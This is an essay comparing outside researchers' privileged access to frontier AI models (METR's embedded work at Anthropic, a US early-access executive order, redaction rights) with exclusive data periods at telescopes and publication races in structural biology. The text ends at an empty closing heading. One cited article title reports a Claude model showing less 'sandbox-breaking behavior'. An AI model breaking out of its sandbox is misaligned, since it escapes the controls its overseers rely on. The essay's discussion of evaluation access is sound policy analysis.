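# Exclusive pre-publication access windows for external researchers studying frontier AI systems

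## What an exclusive window is, and who gets inside access to AI models

An **exclusive window** is a fixed period in which only chosen researchers may analyse certain material or publish on it. Astronomers have long used such windows, and other fields have their own versions. Outside researchers who study frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) also see things that other researchers cannot, but they get that advantage in a different way.

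An astronomer who wins time on a large telescope commonly has up to a year of exclusive access to the images. She can recheck the calibration and abandon a bad idea without hurry, because no rival can open the files. The observatory then moves them to a public archive, so anyone who doubts her result can redo the work.

Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, worked inside Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed employees about fifteen times and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage. METR then published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative.

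The astronomer's head start comes from a rule that sets an end date. No AI developer (the company that builds and controls a model) is known to have published an agreement that gives an outside evaluator a similar window. Exclusivity in AI instead results from developers admitting few outsiders. METR, for example, has its position because Anthropic lets very few people in, and the redacted evidence doesn't go into a public archive.

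### Windows, embargoes and vetoes

Several other arrangements also leave the public waiting, and people easily confuse them with a window.

An **embargo** is an agreement not to publish before a set date or event. Scientific journals often send reporters a paper some days early, on condition that they publish nothing before a stated hour. Because the reporters all have the same paper and deadline, each can call a critic of the study without worrying that another newspaper will publish first. Makers of phones and video games do much the same with reviewers, who get some days to test the product, while the company gets a burst of coverage at a time it chooses. If a publisher holds reviews back until after a game goes on sale, the first customers have to buy it without reading any. Unlike an embargo, which restricts the people who already have the material, an exclusive window restricts everyone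 else.

Other terms concern the access-giver, meaning whoever controls the material, be it an observatory or a company. With an **approval right**, the access-giver can block publication. With a **redaction right**, it can have certain information removed, and the rest appears. A **courtesy draft** is a draft that the researcher shows the access-giver for comment, and the access-giver has no power to block it. (A researcher who hopes for a second invitation may still take the comments rather seriously.)

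Later sections use three more terms. **Scooping** means publishing a result before another team that was working on it. **Reserved first publication** is a custom from genome projects in which the data are open to everyone, but the producers get to publish the first overall analysis. In **coordinated disclosure**, someone who finds a flaw tells the responsible party first and the public after an agreed time.

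Laid along one timeline, the arrangements act at different points and help different people.

| Stage | What can act here | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The access-giver picks the researchers; an exclusive window opens | The chosen researchers |
| Analysis | The window keeps rivals away from the material | The chosen researchers |
| Draft | The researchers send a courtesy draft | Researchers, who catch errors; the access-giver, which learns what is coming |
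| Review | The access-giver uses a redaction or approval right | The access-giver |
| Publication | An embargo fixes the date | Whoever set the date |
| Opening to others | The window closes and anyone may analyse the material | Rivals, critics, the public |

An exclusive window protects the researcher from rivals, while an approval right protects whoever grants access from the researcher. A contract can contain either, both or neither. METR, for example, is subject to redactions without a veto, but some of Anthropic's other evaluators need the company's approval to publish. A developer could promise an evaluator six months without competitors and still block the report afterward.

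### Who sees a new model, and in what order

A developer's own staff get access first. *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues, reports that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Its example is Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced abilities relevant to cyberattacks, which staff could use at least six weeks before the company announced it.

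Government testers often come next. Britain's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. The AI Security Institute's US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to submit models to CAISI before release, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have since done the same, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*.

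On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026, Federal Register), which gave agencies sixty days to design a voluntary framework for early government access to AI models. Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development counts as a "covered frontier model", a label that the director of the National Security Agency applies using a classified test of cyber abilities. The developer can then give the government access for up to thirty days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the government can help to choose. The order expressly rules out any mandatory licence or preclearance.

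This preview looks like the closest thing in AI policy to an exclusive window, since it has a maximum length and an order of precedence. But an astronomer's year of exclusive access ends in a paper and an open archive, while the preview comes with nondisclosure requirements and the agencies given access have no duty to publish anything. De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that, days after the signing, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop issuing public reports of its assessments.

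Observers disagree about how voluntary the preview is. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company responded by suspending both models for every customer. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners, and said that the government had asked for this. A broad launch was approved in July. The Center for American Progress, a think tank hostile to the administration, published *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The sequence of events gives that reading some support, because a company that has just watched a competitor lose its product will not treat a government request as optional. But OpenAI complied without an order, and De Mooy, who is also critical, accepts that a security review before release is reasonable in principle. She objects to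 the lack of rules. Nobody outside knows when the thirty days start, what justifies an extension or what happens when the period ends. Roughly a hundred organisations had early access by August, and the government had published no criteria for choosing them. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* called membership possibly one of the hottest tickets in corporate America.

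The administration finalised the framework in August but had still not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A month later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments, which matters to the British institute. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are one critic's view. The order describes early access for trusted partners as a way to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, so it is unclear whether a nonprofit evaluator counts as one.

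The framework has not excluded outside testers altogether. The British institute, METR and Frontier Design all tested Anthropic's latest model before its release in November 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Developers normally pick such evaluators themselves, but OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* once invited safety researchers to apply for access to the company's next models, with applications closing on 10 January 2025.

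Selected customers get access after the evaluators or overlap with them. The practice goes back at least to 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and shared it with partners. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* traces this precedent forward to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend critical software. The article also warns that access before release can come to look like a mark of superior evidence, even though tests at that stage are limited and often use harmless stand-ins for the dangerous task.

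The public gets access last, and may never get quite the same system. Anthropic's latest release offers one underlying model under two names, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations with beneficial uses in those fields can apply for Mythos 5.2. When Fable's safeguards block a request, an older Claude model answers it, according to Help Net Security. So a scientist with an ordinary account who wants to check an evaluator's finding about hacking ability will be testing a different system, whereas astronomers can check a finding against the same image once a telescope's archive opens.

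### What inside access contains, and why developers ration it

**Privileged access** means access to models, data, staff or documents that the public does not have. Hurel and colleagues sort access to the model itself into levels. With black-box access, an evaluator sends questions and sees only the answers. Grey-box access gives a limited view of the internals, such as the activations (the numbers the network computes as it runs). White-box access extends to the weights, the architecture, the training data and the development documents.

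Much of the information evaluators value comes from outside the model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot exercise that METR ran in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company let METR use its most capable internal model and see its raw chain of thought, the text a model produces as it works towards an answer. Each also shared non-public information on how its staff used and monitored AI and on the pace of progress. For an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees.

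An **embedded assessment** goes further and gives outsiders employee-like access. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators can watch models develop during training and follow decisions about how to build and deploy them. It also says that no standards yet exist for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters report, says that six METR employees have company hardware and office space at Anthropic but cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

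Developers give two main reasons for holding back, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states both. Some safety information would help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Hurel and colleagues add that access itself creates security risks. An evaluator's account gives thieves, possibly state-backed, another way to steal the model or strip out its safeguards. Passwords leak, and permissions can remain active after the work ends. Google funded that project, and developers joined evaluators and security specialists in its workshops, so one would expect it to take company worries seriously. The worries are still plausible, because a stolen model cannot be recalled.

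The commercial reason is harder to weigh because an evaluator may need the information a company considers a trade secret. A person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also bear on a model's risks, which leads to disputes and redactions. For example, METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace drew on training compute, which Anthropic explicitly lists as sensitive. Reuters also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, though Anthropic had since become more open. Experts quoted by Reuters also worry about the reviewers' independence, because the companies choose them.

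These are all reasons for a developer to admit fewer people, but not to protect those it admits from competitors, which is the purpose of a telescope's exclusive window.

### Credit, care and checking

The argument for a head start is that someone who spent months designing an observation, or a test of an AI model, deserves a fair chance at the first paper, and without that chance may rush the work or not start it. The drawback is that while one team holds the material, nobody else can catch its mistakes or build on what it got right.

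The balance between the two depends on how quickly the subject changes. Most galaxies will look the same next year, but an AI model can be superseded within months. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, followed by Fable 5.1 and then, on 9 November, Fable 5.2. A year-long window on Fable 5 would have continued for many months after it stopped being the company's newest model.

It also depends on whether checking is delayed or never happens. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's figure of about twice the earlier pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times under alternative choices in the analysis. To its credit, METR disclosed that range itself. An astronomer's critics can rerun the analysis with different choices once the archive opens, but METR's critics can never do that with the redacted evidence.

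## How competition to publish first affects research

An exclusive access window is worth its drawbacks only if researchers who fear losing a race do worse work. There is good evidence that they do, most of it from one branch of biology. Because this evidence is about races, it supports exclusive windows only indirectly.

### The priority rule

Under the **priority rule**, scientists give most of the credit for a discovery to whoever publishes it first. Journal editors apply the rule when they reject a finding that has already appeared elsewhere, and other scientists apply it when they choose whom to cite. Basic discoveries are hard to sell, so credit provides much of the incentive that profit provides in industry, and scientists fight over it, as Newton and Leibniz did over calculus. Robert Gallo and Luc Montagnier fought so bitterly over the discovery of HIV that two governments had to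 broker a settlement, as the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein recount in *Race to the Bottom* (2025).

Once the first paper is out, a second team that did the same work cannot prove that it would have finished without reading it. This is a reason to give the second team less credit, though doing so may seem unfair.

Suppose two laboratories hit on the same idea. Each knows that the winner will get more credit, so each works harder, and the public gets the result sooner. The rule also gives both of them a reason to publish at all, because a result in a drawer earns nothing. But they are now paying for the same experiment twice, and neither counts the loss it inflicts on the other, so too many teams may crowd into a promising topic. The sociologist Robert Merton collected 264 cases of multiple discovery, a count that Stein shows in her lectures. (The second result isn't pure waste, since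 it can confirm the first.)

Laboratories competing to publish first have to decide when to stop working on a paper, since another month would improve it but also give a rival another month. In Hill and Stein's model, a scientist weighs the importance of the project, the quality she can reach and the share of credit she can expect. Quality rises with time and then levels off, while her expected credit falls because a longer project gives a rival more chance to finish first. She therefore stops earlier than she would without competition, and earlier still if the winner's share of the credit is large or a rival is likely to exist.

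The most important problems attract the most rivals, which suggests that scientists will do their most hurried work on them. Darwin similarly complained that the custom of honouring whoever first named a species put "a premium on hasty and careless work".

### What coming second costs

Measuring the effect of the priority rule requires finding teams that were working on the same question at the same time, including those that gave up after losing. In most fields, teams that give up leave no record. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found an exception in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. A team typically grows a crystal of the protein, fires X-rays at it and builds an atomic model that fits the resulting pattern. Journals require the team to upload the model to a public archive, the Protein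 Data Bank, before the paper appears. Nobody else can see the model until the archive releases it, usually on publication and at the latest a year after the upload.

Hill and Stein counted a race whenever one team's structure was released while another team's structure of the same or a very similar protein was already in the archive but still hidden, so the second team had finished without seeing the first team's answer. They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5 percent of all projects.

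In one case, a team at the University of California, Irvine, deposited the structure of an enzyme bound to its partner protein in March 2013, and a team at Leiden University deposited a nearly identical structure a week later. Irvine's structure came out two months before Leiden's. The Irvine paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years, while the Leiden paper appeared in the *Journal of Molecular Biology* and received 39.

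Across all the races, losing papers received 21 percent fewer citations over five years than winning papers, a split of about 56 to 44 in the winners' favor. They were also about 20 percent less likely to reach a top-ten journal. Most losing teams still published, and their losses, though real, were smaller than in economists' models of such races, which often assume that the winner takes everything.

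Much of the citation loss from publishing second came through editors' decisions. Among pairs in which both papers reached ranked journals, the citation gap was 16 percent, and it shrank to 4 percent once Hill and Stein controlled for journal. Papers that followed within a month lost no citations, while those about eight months behind lost roughly half. Scientists on losing teams received about 20 percent fewer citations to their later work, and those early in their careers received 34 percent fewer.

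The penalty for losing probably doesn't just reflect stronger laboratories winning more often. Winners came somewhat more often from highly ranked universities, but the two sides' structures were about equally good, and adjusting for the teams' locations and past records hardly changed the estimates.

Reputation also affected each laboratory's share of citations. A well-known laboratory that published before an obscure one received 65 percent of the pair's citations, while an obscure laboratory that published first received only 46 percent. An exclusive window can guarantee that an unknown team publishes first, but not that other researchers will read its paper.

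Scientists expect much worse than this. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists to imagine having just finished a very promising project, then compared their answers with the archive's data.

| | What biologists expected | All projects in the archive | Projects most like the imagined one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first, after the work is finished | 27% | 3% | 8% |
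| Chance that the losing paper still gets published | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Citations lost by coming second | 59% | 21% | about 14% |

Some of the gap between the perceived and actual odds of being scooped may come from the biologists having a looser idea of scooping, since a rival can spoil a paper without solving exactly the same protein. Even so, researchers act on the odds they believe, so a team may be cutting corners to avoid a risk several times smaller than it thinks. Telling researchers the true odds would have far fewer drawbacks than closing data to everyone else.

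### Speed and quality

*Scooped!* measures how losing the race to publish affects scientists. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein studied how the fear of losing affects the quality of the work. They needed a measure of quality that doesn't depend on fame or citations, so they combined three measures from the Protein Data Bank into an index: how fine the detail in the X-ray data is, how well the atomic model fits a portion of the data that the team set aside for testing, and how many of the protein's building blocks sit at implausible angles. They also estimated each protein's scientific potential by predicting its citations from facts known before the work began, such as the organism it came from and how many papers had already discussed it.

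Their sample held 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind. Leaving aside the groups described below, they compared proteins near the top of the range of potential (the 90th percentile) with proteins near the bottom (the 10th). The high-potential proteins were about 4 percentage points more likely to be in a race, against a base of roughly 6 percent. Teams finished them about two and a half months faster, and the quality index was 0.7 standard deviations lower. (A standard deviation is a measure of how widely the scores spread, and 0.7 of one is a large gap.)

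Important proteins may also be harder to study, which could explain the quality gap. Adjusting for protein size, a good predictor of difficulty, reduced the gap by only about a tenth. But size doesn't capture everything, so Hill and Stein looked for scientists who worked on similar proteins with less reason to race. They found these in structural-genomics groups, publicly funded consortia that aim to map as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups published papers on only 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent for other laboratories.

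The consortia had less reason to race, but they were faster overall, by more than a year on average, and often released a structure without writing a paper. Hill and Stein therefore compared how each group's behaviour changed as the proteins became more important, rather than comparing their speeds directly. Ordinary laboratories sped up, while the consortia slowed down slightly. Quality fell in both groups, but more steeply in the ordinary laboratories. For proteins with low potential, the two groups' work was about equally good.

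The difference between the slopes is the estimated effect of competition, which makes work on high-potential proteins more than four months faster and 0.4 standard deviations lower in quality. The 0.4 figure is probably the most trustworthy number in the study, and it is smaller than the raw gap of 0.7. The rest of the gap could reflect unmeasured difficulty, or the consortia may also have cared a little about publishing first.

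A survey experiment by Hill and Stein points the same way. They told some structural biologists that a rival was very unlikely to be working on their project and others that a rival was very likely. The first group expected to need 17 months to finish, and the second expected to need 11. But the second group scored only 3.4 percent lower on an index of the checks they planned to run, such as repeating key experiments. Either experienced scientists can save a lot of time without dropping many checks, or they don't like to admit to dropping them. A wider round of the survey, with more than 8,000 researchers in ten fields including structural biology, gave broadly similar results.

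Poorer structures matter because designing a drug around a protein requires a fairly detailed picture of it. About 35 percent of the ordinary laboratories' structures fell short of one proposed cutoff. Later teams usually improved on them, closing about three-quarters of the quality gap, but they generally had to grow new crystals and start again. At $120,000 a structure, Hill and Stein estimate that this repeat work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, or between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion under a wider range of assumptions. The exact figure is unreliable because it depends on how many repeats are attributed to racing.

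### From races to exclusive windows

The studies cannot show whether an exclusive window would have prevented much of this, because neither examined one. Each team in a protein race grew its own crystals. The archive hid a team's upload from its rivals, but they could still finish and publish their own version. A telescope's exclusive window, by contrast, keeps everyone else from using the only copy of the data.

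The consortia are also an imperfect comparison for researchers with exclusive access. Consortium members worked more carefully on important proteins because they had less to gain from being first. A researcher with exclusive access may want credit just as much as before and is protected from rivals only temporarily, so the pressure to publish quickly may return as the end of the window approaches.

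An exclusive window that opens when the data arrive, as a telescope's does, would also come too late for some of a structural biologist's most important choices, which she makes while growing the crystal. If she settles for a poor crystal because she is in a hurry, protected time afterward will not improve the X-ray data, though it could still help her improve the model she builds from them.

Astronomers commonly have exclusive access windows but still complain of haste. In interviews for *Insights into the effects of indicators on knowledge production in Astronomy* (2018), one faculty member described pushing out results that another observation or two would have improved significantly. Astronomers also have to show what they did with their last telescope time when they apply for more, so it helps to publish before the next deadline even when no rival is close. One postdoc interviewed for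 *The Evaluation Gap in Astronomy* (2021) said that quality goes down, though a faculty member in the same study said he would rather take his name off a paper than compromise. These interviews can't establish how common the problem is, but they suggest that some of the hurry is due to pressure from employers and funders, which a window does not relieve.

Structural biology in its early decades had a custom much closer to an exclusive access window. A laboratory that announced it had crystallised a protein could usually expect others to let it solve the structure alone. Hill and Stein think this made sense because growing the crystal is largely a matter of luck, so it helps to have several teams trying. Once one team succeeds, solving the structure is mostly patient work, and a second team adds little except pressure. The custom collapsed as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer.

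The Protein Data Bank let depositors keep structures "on hold" for up to a year. *Immediate Release of Crystallographic Data* (1998), a proposal to end the practice, reported that depositors withheld nearly half of new entries from immediate release. That same year, leading journals began to require release at publication. The races Hill and Stein study in *Scooped!* start in 1999, so they cannot be used to test whether scientists worked more carefully under the old policy. Hill and Stein also decline to name an ideal level of competition.

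### How long a window should last: an illustration

If protected time does improve the work, a short formula with invented numbers can illustrate how one might choose its length.

Let t be the length of the window in weeks, and let Q be the value of the analysis if the team had unlimited time. After t weeks the team has produced

Q(1 − e^(−t/τ)),

where e is a constant, about 2.718, and τ (the Greek letter tau) is a number of weeks that sets the pace of the work. After τ weeks the team has reached 63 percent of the full value, and after three times τ it has reached 95 percent. This is the same kind of curve that Hill and Stein assume, rising quickly and then levelling off. Meanwhile each week of delay costs the public an amount c, in the same units as Q. The net benefit of the window is therefore

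Q(1 − e^(−t/τ)) − ct.

Extending the window pays for as long as the next moment of work adds more than the delay costs. The work adds value at a rate of (Q/τ)e^(−t/τ) per week, which shrinks as t grows. Setting that rate equal to c and solving for t gives the best length,

t* = τ ln(Q/(cτ)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The formula holds only when cτ is below Q. Otherwise even the first day costs more than it yields, and the best window is none at all.

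With Q = 100 and τ = 4 weeks, the results are as follows.

| Cost of a week's delay (c) | Best window (t*) | Share of full value reached | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.9 weeks | 96% | 83.1 |
| 5 | 6.4 weeks | 80% | 47.8 |
| 10 | 3.7 weeks | 60% | 23.3 |
| 20 | 0.9 weeks | 20% | 2.1 |

When c rises from 5 to 20, the best window shrinks from more than six weeks to less than one, and even that yields little net benefit. At c = 5, a year-long window would lose 260 points to delay and gain at most 100. A year is the best choice only if the work is slow and little is lost by waiting. With τ = 16 weeks, for example, c would have to be about a quarter of a point per week. Those conditions may fit research on a distant galaxy, but they hardly fit research on a frontier AI model.

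Slower work doesn't always justify a longer window. At c = 5, raising τ from 4 weeks to 7 lengthens the best window slightly, to about 7.3 weeks, but raising it to 16 shortens the best window to 3.6 weeks, because each week then yields too little to justify a longer wait.

The formula leaves out two opposing effects. Rivals with access to the material would check the team's work and add findings of their own, so each closed week does more harm than the delay alone, and the best window is shorter than the formula gives. But some researchers would not begin a project without a head start. If a team needs eight protected weeks to justify months of preparation, it would not do the work for a window of 6.4 weeks. The formula also assumes that the team spends the window working on the material, which may not be true.

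### Would open data catch the errors anyway?

Opponents of exclusive windows can accept that racing makes first papers worse and still prefer open data. If everybody can analyse the material, somebody will soon spot a mistake, and a flawed paper that is quickly corrected may serve the public better than a good paper a year later. The dispute over data from the Webb space telescope is partly about this trade-off.

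An error in the first published result can spread widely before anyone corrects it. In the Protein Data Bank, where anyone can look up a structure's quality scores, structures that were eventually improved took an average of 3.1 years to be replaced by a better version. Other researchers could build on the weaker version in the meantime. The stakes are higher in medicine, where clinical trials may already be well advanced by the time a journal retracts a paper, according to *Novel processes and metrics for a scientific evaluation* (2017). The priority rule also discourages checking, because whoever confirms or repairs a result comes second.

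The strength of this reply depends on what a correction requires. Those 3.1 years mostly reflect the labour of growing a new crystal and starting over. When a critic only needs to download the same files and rerun the analysis, correction can be much faster, and an access window delays the people who would do it. The argument for protected time is therefore strongest where mistakes are hard to fix, and in those cases outsiders often could not have done much with the open data anyway.

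Journals can also reduce the rush to publish by accepting papers on findings that another team has recently published. *eLife* and *PLOS Biology* have both said that they will consider such papers, a policy known as scoop protection. *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help* describes a computer simulation in which rewarding priority pushed researchers towards smaller, less reliable studies, and larger rewards for second results reduced this effect. Real editors may be less willing to reward second results than the simulation assumed. But nearly three-quarters of the citation penalty that Hill and Stein measured came through the journal in which a paper appeared, so editors could remove much of the reason to hurry while the data stayed open to everyone.

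## Telescope and genome data: two ways to protect a first analysis

Journals can reduce the penalty for coming second, but only after two teams have done the work. Observatories and genome projects act earlier, through rules about the data. Observatories typically restrict access to new data for a fixed time, while the big genome projects released theirs within about a day and reserved only the first overall analysis.

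### The Webb telescope's exclusive year

The Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI) runs the James Webb Space Telescope's scientific operations. About once a year, astronomers propose observations, and panels of other astronomers choose among the proposals without knowing who wrote them. Most successful applicants get exclusive access to their data for a year.

NASA chose that default long before the telescope launched. Under NASA's *Data Rights and Data Dissemination* (2010), the year begins when the data are available in a form suitable for analysis. In practice, according to STScI's *Exclusive Access Period*, it begins when the institute has calibrated the exposures and placed them in MAST, its public archive. A team therefore loses none of its year waiting for the processed data.

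A team may still lose some of its exclusive time to poor calibration. In September 2023 Jane Rigby, Webb's senior project scientist, told the telescope's users' committee that the processing software did not yet produce science-ready data for all 17 instrument modes (Rigby 2023, *Goddard & Project Update*). She also wanted no divide between astronomers with special access to experts and those without. A team working in a mode with this problem would have had to spend part of its exclusive year correcting data, and one that knew no instrument specialists probably spent longer.

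The rules restrict access to the data, but much of the project is public. Once the institute accepts a proposal, it publishes the names of the team, the abstract, the targets and the details of every exposure. Anyone can search the archive to see which observations have taken place, and can sign up to be notified when a particular exclusive period ends. So a rival can write the analysis software in advance and wait for the date. The principal investigator (the scientist who leads the project) can give other people early access to the data. The institute's own staff may use the closed data for calibration and operations, but not for research.

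The year of exclusive access runs separately for each visit the telescope makes to a target, which is a problem for teams studying how a target changes over time. Suppose a team observes a planet in January 2026, July 2026 and January 2027. The January 2026 data become public at about the time of the last observation, before the team can compare all three. Redfield, Batalha and colleagues (2024), in *Report of the Working Group on Strategic Exoplanet Initiatives with HST and JWST*, asked for a single period covering such a series.

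STScI's *JWST Key Policies* sets the default protected period at twelve months for programmes of up to 130 hours. The default is zero for larger programmes, calibration work, and treasury programmes, which gather data meant for many kinds of later research. A team can request a period for a programme with a zero default, but it must justify the request, and the panel may approve the observations while refusing the protection. The logic is that a large programme uses much of a scarce telescope's time and usually yields more data than one team can exhaust.

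In Cycle 5 of JWST observations, ten large programmes received 1,430 of about 8,000 hours. Together with the treasury programmes, they will make more than 2,275 hours of data public immediately, according to *STScI Announces the JWST Cycle 5 General Observer Program* (2026). That is a little over a quarter of the total, so the exclusive year still covers most of the telescope's observations.

### Who gets more time

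When it applies, a team can ask for three months of exclusive access, six months or none, and the panels tend to favour such requests. Requests for more than the default need an extremely compelling justification. Once a programme is under way, only the principal investigator may ask for an extension, and the institute's director decides.

According to STScI's *Extensions of Exclusive Access Period*, the institute has granted extra time when the principal investigator took parental leave, fell seriously ill or had a serious personal emergency, and when a member of the team died. It usually refuses when a graduate student or postdoc is doing the key work, when funding or hiring came late, or when the telescope had to repeat a failed observation. Parental leave for anyone other than the principal investigator doesn't count, and neither does having early data become public before the late data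 arrive, as happens to the planet-watching team.

By refusing these extensions, the institute in effect treats ordinary delay as already covered by the twelve months. Many teams include a student, a postdoc or a late hire, and if those circumstances justified an extension, the real default would be longer than a year. The refusals still look harsh, particularly for a doctoral student whose thesis depends on the data.

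### Hubble, radio telescopes and surveys

Astronomers once kept their observations indefinitely, storing their drawings and glass plates in an office or a university vault. Eric Smith of NASA describes that tradition in WRKF's *What's the fairest way to share cosmic views*, an NPR report from 2023. Space telescopes changed this because they send data to the ground electronically and taxpayers pay for them. When the Hubble Space Telescope began work in 1990, NASA compromised on a year of exclusive access followed by a public archive.

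The Space Telescope Science Institute halved Hubble's exclusive access period to six months for observations from late 2017 onward, despite strong objections from astronomers. Under a rule that remains, if an astronomer's Hubble observation duplicates one by a scientist with guaranteed time, the institute may withhold her own data from her, usually until the other team's data become public.

The National Radio Astronomy Observatory (NRAO) in the United States has instead lengthened its exclusive periods. It used to allow at most 12 months, or 24 for students who had registered the observations as part of a thesis. From semester 26A, in early 2026, the normal maximum for regular and large proposals is 24 months, according to NRAO's *Proprietary Periods and Observational Data Access*, which gives no reason for the change. As a result, students no longer get more time than other researchers.

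NRAO also counts the exclusive period from a programme's last observation rather than from each one. If the first and last observations are eight months apart, the earliest data can stay closed for 32 months, compared with 12 on Webb.

| Facility | Normal exclusive period | When it starts | What opens sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb | 12 months | For each visit, when calibrated data reach the archive | Large, treasury and calibration programmes, at once |
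| Hubble | 6 months | For each visit | Large, treasury and calibration programmes, at once |
| NRAO telescopes | Up to 24 months (12 before semester 26A) | After the last observation | Urgent observations, within 6 months or less |
| TESS and Roman | None | Does not apply | Everything |

TESS, NASA's survey of nearby stars for planets, has never had a proprietary period. For the Roman Space Telescope, NASA's next large observatory, Levenson, Bright and Murray (2024), in *STScI Town Hall*, promised that all data would be public immediately. Both telescopes mainly carry out broad surveys, so few astronomers can say that a particular image exists because of their idea. A small team that thought of a Webb observation and argued for it has a much stronger claim to a head start.

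### The plan to end Webb's exclusive year

Well before Webb launched, NASA considered shortening its exclusive period. By March 2015 the institute's director had recommended six months, and a NASA science working group had endorsed the idea. Smith (2015), in *General Observers Exclusive Use Period Policy*, argued that Webb would have a limited life and that astronomers write better proposals when they can see earlier results. For example, the most recent proposals were due on 30 September 2026, when data with an exclusive period were public only if they had reached the archive by the end of September 2025. With a six-month period, applicants could also have used data archived through March 2026.

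The stronger push came in August 2022, when the White House told federal agencies to make the results of publicly funded research free to read, along with the data behind published papers, by the end of 2025. NASA considered going further and opening all the data it pays for, whether or not anyone had published on them. Horizons' *No more data protection for the James Webb Space Telescope?* described the plan as cutting the exclusive period to six months and possibly ending it later. Photonics Online (2023) repeated remarks by Michael New, a senior NASA science official, who treated the change as certain and only its timing as undecided. *James Webb Space Telescope managers weigh whether to release its data* (Greenfieldboyce, 2023) reported that Smith thought new missions should plan for no exclusive time.

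Jason Wright, an astronomer at Pennsylvania State University, argued for keeping the one-year exclusive period in *NASA's Plan to Make JWST Data Immediately Available Will Hurt Astronomy*, published in Scientific American. An astronomer may spend years on an idea and months on a proposal. If the data go straight to a public archive, somebody else can download them and publish the result first, which Wright says has already happened. To prevent this, the astronomer must hurry, skip checks and, if she can, work nights and weekends. Parents, carers, students and college teachers often can't, so they lose the most.

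Wright also disputes the argument that open data are fairer to poorly funded scientists. In his view, the only data they would gain are data that somebody else is already working on. They could occasionally scoop a richer group, but richer groups would scoop them more often. New's answer was to give disadvantaged astronomers more resources. Wright replies that money buys time only piecemeal, for example by paying for a lab assistant or a nanny, whereas an exclusive period gives the same time to everyone who wins an observation.

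This argument is persuasive about people who win telescope time, but it gives too little weight to everyone else. A Webb image of a distant galaxy also contains other galaxies, and another astronomer can use it to study a question the original team never thought of. Alessandra Aloisi, then head of the institute's science mission office, stressed this in the NPR report. Smith noted in 2015 that there were already more studies based on the Hubble and Chandra archives than studies by the original observers. People who use the archive this way aren't scooping anybody, yet they wait the full year, as rivals do.

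Exclusive periods therefore help researchers at small institutions who win telescope time, but make their colleagues who don't win any wait for the data. Eilat Glikman of Middlebury College, whose teaching load limits her research, estimates that she spent two weeks of full-time work on her first successful Hubble proposal. Another group once found the same result in her newly public data while she and a colleague were still writing it up, and she fears that this would happen regularly without exclusive periods. Joshua Peek, who runs the archive, said in Physics Today's *NASA science moves toward greater sharing of data and software* that early-career scientists and researchers from smaller institutions and poorer countries use it heavily.

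Students have a clearer interest in keeping the period. Jackie Faherty of the American Museum of Natural History supports open data in principle, but she disliked working on early Webb observations that had no exclusive period, and she saw that the strain was worst for younger scientists with less experience and more at stake. Peek, who supports open archives, agreed that some protection for graduate students was reasonable. Aloisi suggested that a student's inexperience or a heavy teaching load might justify an exception if open data became the rule. Teams in these circumstances often want more than a year today, but a student's thesis doesn't qualify them for an extension.

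For the public, the harm from waiting is mostly slower science. The astronomer Lisa Storrie-Lombardi told Physics Today that the research still gets done if data come out a bit later, so taxpayers aren't cheated. Stephanie Douglas of Lafayette College made a related point in Popular Science's *A fierce competition will decide James Webb Space Telescope's next views*, doubting that the general public wants to do the deeper analysis. Both are probably right about most people. But a year is a long time for a telescope that nobody can repair, since observations that would have followed from an early result may come too late. (Webb's accurate launch saved a lot of fuel, which makes this less urgent than it seemed in 2015.)

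### What NASA and its partners decided

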